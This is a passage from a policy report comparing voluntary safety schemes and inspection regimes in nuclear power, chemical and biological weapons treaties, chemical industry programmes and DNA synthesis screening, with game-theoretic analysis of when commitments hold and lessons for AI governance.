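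The American record seems to show that INPO could often persuade a willing company to aim higher than the rules, but needed someone who could close the plant when a company was unwilling. Its reviews also missed some problems, since operators neglected their voluntary severe accident guidelines while INPO was inspecting them.

The arrangement is now under some strain. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several of the others said it was too early to commit or gave no answer. Newcomers have not seen INPO make a plant more profitable, and some regard it as red tape. Nieh has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections partly on the grounds that the industry's safety culture is strong. If the NRC cuts inspections while newcomers stay out, INPO will have less of the backing it had at Peach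 Bottom.

### The weaker world version

After Chernobyl, operators in other countries wanted an organization like INPO, and in 1989 they formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Nearly every nuclear power company in the world belongs to it. WANO copied INPO's peer reviews but put much less pressure on plants to improve. Before Fukushima, a plant could go six years between reviews and received no overall grade. WANO also had no single regulator or insurer backing it, because its members answered to dozens of governments.

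TEPCO was a member of WANO when the tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi. WANO had not focused on plant design or preparation for severe accidents, which were the plant's main weaknesses. After the accident, WANO decided to review plants every four years and to cover both subjects.

### An INPO for AI?

Several authors have proposed that AI companies copy parts of the nuclear industry's self-regulation. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. It argues that voluntary schemes can be important because the AI companies hold much of the expertise and money. It makes five recommendations to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up, and two to national regulators.

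In 2026 David Victor, a policy professor who sits on INPO's advisory board, argued in the Los Angeles Times that a small group of big American AI companies should start reviewing one another and then let others join. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters, suggested in Live Science that companies evaluate each other's models before release. He thinks this would work only with public authority behind it and would otherwise amount to "trust-me rhetoric".

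In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a rival plan for a body like the one that polices American stockbrokers, which the industry funds and a federal agency supervises. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026).

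AI companies meet some of the conditions INPO worked under. Only a few are at the frontier, fewer than there were nuclear utilities in 1979. They also share a reputation to some extent, and Trout thinks an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole industry. But he points out that a shared reputation also tempts each company to be careless and rely on the others' good name. And no accident has yet frightened AI companies as Three Mile Island frightened the utilities, and Victor doubts that any incident so far has been bad enough to do so.

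Competition is a more serious obstacle. Most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they gave away little of value by lending an engineer to another plant, and state regulators generally let them charge customers for safety work. AI companies compete for the same customers. Victor expects few of them to lend out key staff or risk their trade secrets, though he thinks a review body could hire enough engineers who worry about keeping AI under control.

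The reviewers would also need to know what good practice looks like. INPO could draw on decades of experience running reactors, much of it from the US Navy. Nguyen and colleagues say that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate soon goes out of date because the systems keep changing.

AI also lacks most of the outside support that INPO had. Trout finds that AI companies have insurance for many small accidents but almost none for catastrophes, so no insurer has much reason to insist that they join a safety body. He suggests making catastrophe insurance compulsory.

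AI also has no equivalent of the NRC. Developers submit models to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation voluntarily, and its budget is $15 million, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. The government can still act abruptly, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model. But that was a one-off order, not part of a system of standing licences and resident inspectors. A review body set up under these conditions would be more like WANO before Fukushima than like INPO.

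## Do weapons treaties work better with inspections than without them?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both ban weapons made with dual-use science, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. The biological treaty forbids its members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons. The chemical treaty does the same for toxic chemicals, and it set up an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Both treaties are binding and nearly every country has joined both, so comparing them isolates the effect of inspections better than most of the nuclear record does.

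### The Soviet germ programme

When Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, it thought ordinary verification would be impossible. The Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors on its soil. Western governments readily accepted a treaty without inspections because they thought germs made poor weapons, and President Nixon had already renounced them in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. Under the treaty, a member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

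The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines while developing weapons with the military. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said that one plant in Kazakhstan could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run.

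In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention but had no right to inspect the plant, and Western scientists argued for years over whether meat was the cause.

The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw far more production equipment than vaccines required, and a chamber built for explosive tests. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered its closure. Foreigners later visited more of the civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military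 laboratories, so outsiders do not know whether all the work stopped.

### Reports that nobody checks

In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to send one another yearly reports. These now cover high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025). Members are not legally required to file them. According to *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, no more than half of the members filed a report in any year before 2021. By early December 2025, 117 of the 189 members, or 62 per cent, had filed that year's report, which CBW Events (2025) counted as the sixth record year in a row.

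A higher share of states filing reports is welcome, but it is weak evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union filed reports in the late 1980s that omitted its weapons programme.

Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators tried to add checks to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their draft protocol would have required states to declare certain sites, accept visits to them and admit investigators at short notice after an accusation. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American defence research and companies' trade secrets. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks.

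The members put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they created a working group that also decides by consensus. Its last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026. By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned them that the whole process could implode if they failed to agree on the rest.

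Even if every member agreed to the draft, it would not create any inspectors. It would set up another working group to discuss verification, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes delegates still debating whether that group could consider anything legally binding. The United States had raised questions about that phrase, and Iran and Russia have objected to other parts of the report. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the members' annual meeting had already failed to agree on its own programme of work in December 2025.

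President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, found no expert who thought AI could fill the treaty's verification gap alone, and no further action by the US government as of that December. Software might help analysts compare reports and spot oddities, but it cannot give anyone the right to enter a laboratory, which the treaty's members have refused to grant for 50 years.

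### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members had to declare their chemical weapons and the plants that had made them, then destroy both while OPCW inspectors watched. They also report every year on civilian chemicals, which the treaty sorts into three lists, or schedules:

- Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin, a nerve agent, which have almost no peaceful use. A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks.
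- Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks that is one step away from mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War gas that factories now use in huge quantities to make plastics.

Countries must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of most other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. In Britain, companies and universities send their figures to the government, which passes them on within 90 days of the end of the year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

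Inspectors then visit some of these sites. A plant handling Schedule 2 chemicals gets at least 48 hours' notice, and one handling Schedule 3 or other organic chemicals gets five days. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and may take samples. The OPCW used to plan 241 industry inspections a year, but it cut back during the pandemic and planned 200 for both 2024 and 2025. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so at that rate an average site would be inspected about once every 25 years, though inspectors visit riskier sites more often.

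Companies worried that inspectors would take their secrets, and the rules do much to prevent this. Inspectors may see only what they need to check the declaration. Company staff can take any photographs for them, and sensitive papers can stay in a locked container at the plant. If inspectors analyse a sample, they can set the instrument to compare it only with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty. They then learn whether the sample contains any of those chemicals, but not what else is in it.

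Inspectors also sign secrecy agreements, and a special commission hears disputes over leaks. *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), a speech by the OPCW's deputy head, describes strict confidentiality as essential because the inspections are intrusive. The public therefore sees totals and general findings rather than a report on each factory, much as with nuclear safeguards.

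The treaty has done best with declared weapons. By July 2023 its members had destroyed every declared stockpile. Ouvry, a French maker of protective equipment, puts the verified total at over 72,000 tonnes. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. Both missed the final deadline of April 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. The other members accepted the delay in return for more reporting, since both countries were plainly still destroying their weapons.

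### The inspection nobody has asked for

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are limited to declared sites. For undeclared sites, the treaty provides challenge inspections, which on paper are stronger than anything in ordinary nuclear safeguards. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a request only if three quarters of its members vote to block it within 12 hours. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival. It can then cover equipment and negotiate over what inspectors see, but it must let them inside the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

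No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, and the suspect would have more than four days to clean up. If inspectors then found nothing, they would in effect have cleared the suspect. The threat of an inspection did not deter Syria, though it may deter other countries from cheating, as some supporters think.

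Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The attack killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence cited in Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation shipped out during a civil war and destroyed. This must have limited what the government could do later.

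The declaration was incomplete, however. OPCW staff spent years questioning its gaps and contradictions, and in 2023 the organisation still could not consider it accurate and complete, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The attacks continued, and in April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators found the same chemical traces in that sarin as in samples from the declared stockpile, so the earlier inspections helped them to identify the culprit. But counting sarin could not have prevented the many other attacks that used chlorine, which waterworks everywhere need and which countries do not normally have to declare.

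Punishment for the attacks in Syria was slow. Russia used its veto to end a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW in November 2017. The following June, the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation itself name those responsible. In 2021 they took away Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member, as Newsday reported.

In Syria, as in Iraq in 1991, inspectors saw what the government had hidden only after it lost a war. They got proper access after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. By March 2026 they had visited eight undeclared locations, and one sample had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). In May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The new government added a production plant, two storage sites and the munitions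 to Syria's declaration in June, and the OPCW restored the country's rights on 9 July. In early November a team found what was probably more weapons equipment, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

Russia is the other serious failure. It finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner found the perfume bottle that had held the poison. A British public inquiry concluded in 2025 that Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack. In August 2020, a poison from the same family nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

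OPCW laboratories confirmed which poison was involved in each case, and in 2019 the members added Novichoks to Schedule 1. But an assassin needs only a few grams, and routine visits to chemical plants had no realistic chance of finding so little. Britain and its allies expelled Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, but none of them asked for a challenge inspection.

### What the contrast can show

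The two records seem to favour inspection heavily, but biological weapons are much harder to inspect for than chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of sarin to fight with it, and somewhere to store it. A bacterium that divides every half hour can in principle become about 280 trillion in a day, so a government could destroy its stock before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a frozen vial. Vaccine makers also use the same fermenters as weapons makers. In 1999 and 2000, American defence researchers built a small plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment and made about a kilogram of a harmless powder resembling anthrax. Inspectors would have struggled to tell what such a plant was for.

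Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite the chemical treaty among their models for controlling the computing power that developers use to train AI. A similar difference arises here, because large stocks of chips are bulky and countable, like chemical shells, while a trained model is easier to copy and hide.

Governments also accepted inspectors more readily for weapons they no longer much wanted. In 1985, eight years before the chemical treaty opened for signature, the US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. Much of the 72,000 tonnes would probably have been destroyed anyway, though perhaps more slowly, and neither side could have been as sure that the other was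 complying. Egypt and North Korea have never joined the treaty, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

The biological treaty complicates this explanation, because Western governments saw little value in germ weapons too. The Soviet leaders did value them, and could sign safely because nobody would check whether they complied. If the treaty had required inspections, they might have given up the programme, but they might equally have refused to sign.

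CBW Events gives the biological weapons treaty much of the credit for the fact that these weapons did not spread as widely as many people feared. That seems plausible, but without inspections no one can tell how many of the treaty's members comply.

Better evidence comes from the few occasions when inspectors looked for biological weapons. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq repeatedly visited a plant at Al Hakam that supposedly made animal feed. The visits could not disprove this, so they traced Iraq's imports. Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, while its hospitals needed well under a tonne a year, and it could not account for some 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. Inspection can work in biology, at least when inspectors have years of access and a supplier's records to check against. The protocol that the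 United States rejected in 2001 would have given them much less than that.

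## How have voluntary safety schemes fared in chemicals and gene synthesis?

The chemical and biological weapons treaties bind governments, but companies and laboratories that handle dangerous chemicals and germs have also made voluntary safety promises. Economists have measured what these promises achieved in the American chemical industry. They could compare members of the industry's scheme with nonmembers, which was impossible for INPO, because most chemical companies never joined and American law required all large plants to report their toxic pollution every year.

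### Responsible Care

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas that killed thousands of people. The plant's majority owner was an American company, Union Carbide, and the following August a leak at another of its plants, in West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. According to Nash, trade associations have tended to write environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe, and the chemical industry was plainly one of these after Bhopal.

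Canadian chemical producers began a scheme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989, according to *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). To belong to the association, a company had to accept the scheme's codes, which covered matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. But each company graded its own progress, and the association did not publish the grades.

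This let companies join, do little and benefit from the other members' good reputation. A company with a poor record may be especially eager to join, because membership makes its record look better than it is.

In 2000 King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was happening. For about 1,500 chemical companies, members and non-members, they compared each plant's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Pollution fell across the industry in the decade they studied. But members improved more slowly than non-members, as the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

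A comparison like this can mislead if the companies that joined were already different. Perhaps they had older plants that were harder to clean up, and would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies. One of their methods used the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, if regulators are pressing a company about pollution in Ohio, it may join Responsible Care to improve its image, but that pressure should not directly change what its Texas plant emits. If the Texas plant then pollutes more than similar plants whose owners did not join, membership is the likely reason.

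The economists found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent on average. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership set a plant back by roughly three and a half years. If a company responded to pressure in Ohio by moving polluting work to Texas, however, the economists' method would wrongly attribute the effect to Responsible Care.

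In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that membership reduced accidents by about 3 a year for every 100 plants, or roughly 69 per cent. So the scheme seems to have done well at preventing accidents but failed to reduce emissions. A likely explanation is that an explosion can wreck a company's own plant and make the news, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people and few of them notice it.

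Economists have also found conflicting results for voluntary pollution schemes more generally. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found them quite effective and others that found them useless or worse.

When the Duke Chronicle asked the trade association about the pollution findings in 2002, its representative replied that the association had since replaced the old codes with a new management system. It had also added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member had to get independent certification, which *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* calls a major change. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the scheme.

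Certification dealt with the most obvious weakness, that companies assessed themselves. But the auditor certifies a management system, and a company can have good procedures on paper and still pollute heavily. The data in both 2013 studies end in 2001, so their results, good and bad, apply to the scheme before outsiders checked it.

### When the chemical security rules lapsed

The United States has also done roughly the reverse, removing a binding rule and leaving a voluntary one. From 2007 the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards applied to plants that held dangerous amounts of certain chemicals, which attackers might steal for a bomb or release as a toxic cloud. Plants had to report what they held, and those the government judged high-risk had to write a security plan, carry it out and admit inspectors. By 2023 about 3,200 plants were in the high-risk group.

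The programme had trouble finding plants that did not report. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The depot had held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold but had never reported it to the Department of Homeland Security. The department's inspectors could check only the plants they knew about, much like the nuclear inspectors in Iraq.

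When inspectors did visit plants, they found at least one security gap more than a third of the time, according to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme in its later years.

The law behind the standards needed periodic renewal. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but a senator blocked the Senate from considering the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The law expired on 28 July. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reported that it was still lapsed in November 2026.

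CISA could no longer inspect plants, make them report their chemicals or hold them to their security plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*. It encouraged plants to keep their security measures in place and referred them to ChemLock, a free programme it had started in 2021 that offers advice, training and visits from security specialists. Plants don't have to take part, and a plant that accepts a visit can ignore the advice.

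After four months CISA estimated that 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*. The agency had missed hundreds of inspections and had been unable to check about 36,000 workers against the government's terrorist database. Even willing companies cannot run that check themselves, because the government controls the database.

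CISA's figures come from an agency that wanted its powers back, and they count missed checks rather than harm. Many plants have probably kept their fences and cameras, since they had already paid for them. But the inspectors who would have noticed any decline have stopped visiting, so the lapse doesn't establish how well plants behave when security is voluntary.

### Why DNA suppliers screen their orders

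Researchers developing vaccines and drugs can send a DNA sequence to a supplier and receive the molecule by post. In 2002, scientists in New York State showed they could make infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from any live virus. In 2006, a Guardian reporter invented a company and had a harmless fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London.

DNA suppliers began screening orders before any government asked them to. They feared a disaster, but they also had commercial reasons, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) explain in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. An attack using commercial DNA could have ruined the market for all of them. Companies wanted sensible rules in place before something went wrong, and they disliked a 2004 law on smallpox worded so loosely that it might have covered the smallpox vaccine.

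In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol. Members compare every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins, and a human expert reviews any worrying match. Members also check who the customer is. They may sell dangerous sequences only to laboratories doing legitimate research, and they must keep their screening records for eight years.

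Competition did not immediately lower standards. That same year, two of the largest manufacturers had proposed a cheaper method that skipped the human expert. Critics pointed out that it would catch less than many companies' existing checks, and the manufacturers dropped it within months. A 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American research centre, found that most suppliers were following the government's voluntary guidance.

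Suppliers don't have to join the protocol, and some that stay outside it do little screening. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Companies that screen also differ in how sensitive their checks are, partly because governments have not given them a full list of the sequences to look for. The price of DNA keeps falling but the cost of experts does not, so human review takes up a growing share of the price.

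In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company that belongs to the consortium, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system." A supplier that skips screening saves money and may win an order that a careful competitor turned away.

In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a test of 38 suppliers. They had placed orders related to the 1918 influenza virus, which American law tightly controls, and 36 of the suppliers, including 12 members of the consortium, were willing to fill them. The consortium replied that the test was misleading because its members had screened the orders correctly and approved them on the grounds that they came from well-known MIT laboratories.

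This is a fair point about the customer checks, since a supplier is supposed to treat a famous virology or biosecurity laboratory differently from a stranger. It is less reassuring about the 24 suppliers outside the consortium, which had not promised to follow its protocol. An independent body that tested suppliers regularly could have settled the argument, but none existed.

A test in 2025 went better. Scientists from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organisations found that proteins redesigned with AI could get past some screening software. They helped the software's makers fix the flaw before publishing their findings, and the updated tools caught about 97 per cent of the dangerous sequences. Voluntary cooperation worked quickly because the companies wanted to know about the flaw and could repair it without losing customers.

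### From guidance to rules

Some binding law already applied to synthetic DNA. Many countries require a licence to export dangerous sequences, and the United States restricts who may possess the complete genomes of certain viruses. But a company could obey these laws without screening every order. According to Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, most countries rely mainly on export law for enforcement, and regulators must first discover that a company has shipped something dangerous abroad without a licence.

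The US government published voluntary guidance on gene synthesis screening in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. In 2024 it told researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that vouched for their own screening. That requirement was due to take effect in April 2025, but in May President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it within 90 days. They took about a year and a half. Epstein and colleagues found that some researchers were unsure in the meantime which guidance still applied.

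The new policy came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and run every order of 50 or more DNA letters through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test the suppliers. Grant recipients who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

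The American rule is binding on recipients of federal grants, with outside checks and penalties. It does not bind privately funded laboratories or the companies that sell only to them. Large suppliers may well screen everybody, since running two systems would be awkward, but they do not have to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the biologist Drew Endy called the change real progress but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do all this work. The same article quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, who pointed out that the policy covers only newly sold machines, although laboratories already own many older ones.

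Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. The Senate bill, introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department write the regulations. In June, FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) called for a legal requirement. The heads of several leading AI companies and of American DNA manufacturers signed it. Manufacturers have a legitimate reason to want a requirement, because it would stop competitors from undercutting them. Big companies can also absorb the costs of regulation more easily than small ones, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly written rules could entrench the big ones.

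Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. They would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union, whoever the customer is, with fines of up to 5 per cent of annual worldwide revenue. The proposal is wider than the American policy but is not yet law. European health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reported that an Austrian parliamentary committee was still discussing it as a proposal in October, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

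### When scientists stopped their own experiments

Biologists have twice agreed to stop work that worried them, and kept to it both times. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a new germ. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

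Nobody is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to replace the pause with precautions. Most experiments could resume, with stricter containment for riskier ones, and a few stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in 1976 and required the scientists it funded to follow them.

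Several things made the pause easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the work, and the signatories included leaders of the field who were giving up their own experiments. They had asked for a delay of months, and a conference was already planned to end it. Scientists also had little to gain by cheating, because they would get credit for an experiment only by publishing it, which would have revealed the breach. Most of these laboratories depended on public grants and could guess how their funders would react.

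The temptation to break the rules grew once companies became interested. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing other groups to clone the gene for insulin, which promised to be very profitable. The team used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, although the rule against this was by then binding on anyone with NIH money. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the breach became public and led to questions in the Senate.

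The second pause was on bird flu research. In 2011 two groups, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, reported that they had modified the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A public row followed over whether they should publish their methods. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both groups, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to about a year and kept to it.

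Again, only a few laboratories were involved, and the researchers all knew one another. They also had good reason to fear that governments would impose harsher restrictions. NIH had paid for much of the research, and American officials were writing new rules for funding it. When the researchers ended the pause in January 2013, they said that work should restart only in countries that had decided the conditions for doing it, so American-funded laboratories had to wait a little longer.

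The flu researchers had decided for themselves when the danger was under control, and some other scientists thought it was a poor decision. In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous germs in federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. Most of the funding halt lasted until December 2017. A policy issued in July 2026 treats "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that makes germs more harmful, as too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

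## Why do some voluntary commitments hold and others give way?

Scientists kept their promises to pause risky experiments, while chemical companies that joined Responsible Care probably polluted more than they would have if they hadn't joined. A simple calculation explains much of the difference.

Suppose a company gains G by breaking a commitment. Someone detects the breach with probability p, and the company then loses F. On average, cheating costs the company p × F, so self-interest favours keeping the commitment only if

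pF ≥ G

Whether a party keeps a voluntary commitment depends partly on how the gain from breaking it compares with the expected penalty. Economists apply the same reasoning to crime and regulation. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968, is the source of the modern version. The penalty can be a fine, lost customers, sanctions or a rival's retaliation. A commitment should hold without inspectors if breaking it would bring no gain or a loss.

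Suppose skipping a promised safety test saves a company $10 million. If nobody inspects, there may be a 5 per cent chance that the breach becomes public and costs the company $20 million in lost business. The expected loss is only $1 million, so skipping the test pays. Inspectors who catch half of all breaches would raise the expected loss to $10 million, which is just enough to deter the company. Without inspectors, the loss from being caught would have to be $200 million to have the same effect.

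A heavy fine costs a government much less than a large inspectorate. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) show that under the simplest assumptions, the cheapest policy combines the highest possible fine with few inspections. But offenders can't pay more than they own, so if the company in the example is worth $100 million, no fine can deter it unless inspectors catch at least one breach in ten. Becker also noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the chance of conviction mattered more to offenders than how severe the punishment was.

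Inspections can more easily deter a country that weighs the risks than stop one that is determined to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models countries that agree to hold back their AI development. If a country needs 12 months to turn secret work into a decisive lead, a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. Inspectors could achieve that even if they took 31 months on average to discover the work. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to discover the work within about four months on average.

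### Two competing firms

A firm with a rival also has to consider what the rival will do. Each cell in the table below shows firm A's payoff, then firm B's. Higher numbers are better.

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts safety** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by cutting safety and 3 by being careful. If B cuts safety, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by being careful. So A cuts safety either way, and so does B. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both being careful, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

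A pledge changes little here, because A would still gain by cutting safety even if it were certain that B would keep its word. An expected penalty above 1 makes both firms careful, because cutting safety is always worth exactly 1 more than being careful.

Now suppose that cutting safety is dangerous enough to spoil the advantage of getting ahead:

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
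| **A cuts safety** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each firm now prefers to be careful if the other is, but still prefers to cut safety if the other does. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, being careful earns A 4q on average and cutting safety earns 3q + 2(1 − q), so being careful is better when q is above two thirds. A needs good evidence that B will be careful, which an inspector can supply, but no one has to punish either firm. A bare pledge might be enough if the firms already trust each other.

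People who think an AI race is inevitable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes that view and rejects it, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligent AI would be so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma instead. Much depends on whether the competitors believe in the danger, because a firm that thinks the risk is exaggerated will see the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk is.

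*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. At middling levels of risk, both racing and restraint are possible. When the risk is high, the firms can still hold back in equilibrium, but racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

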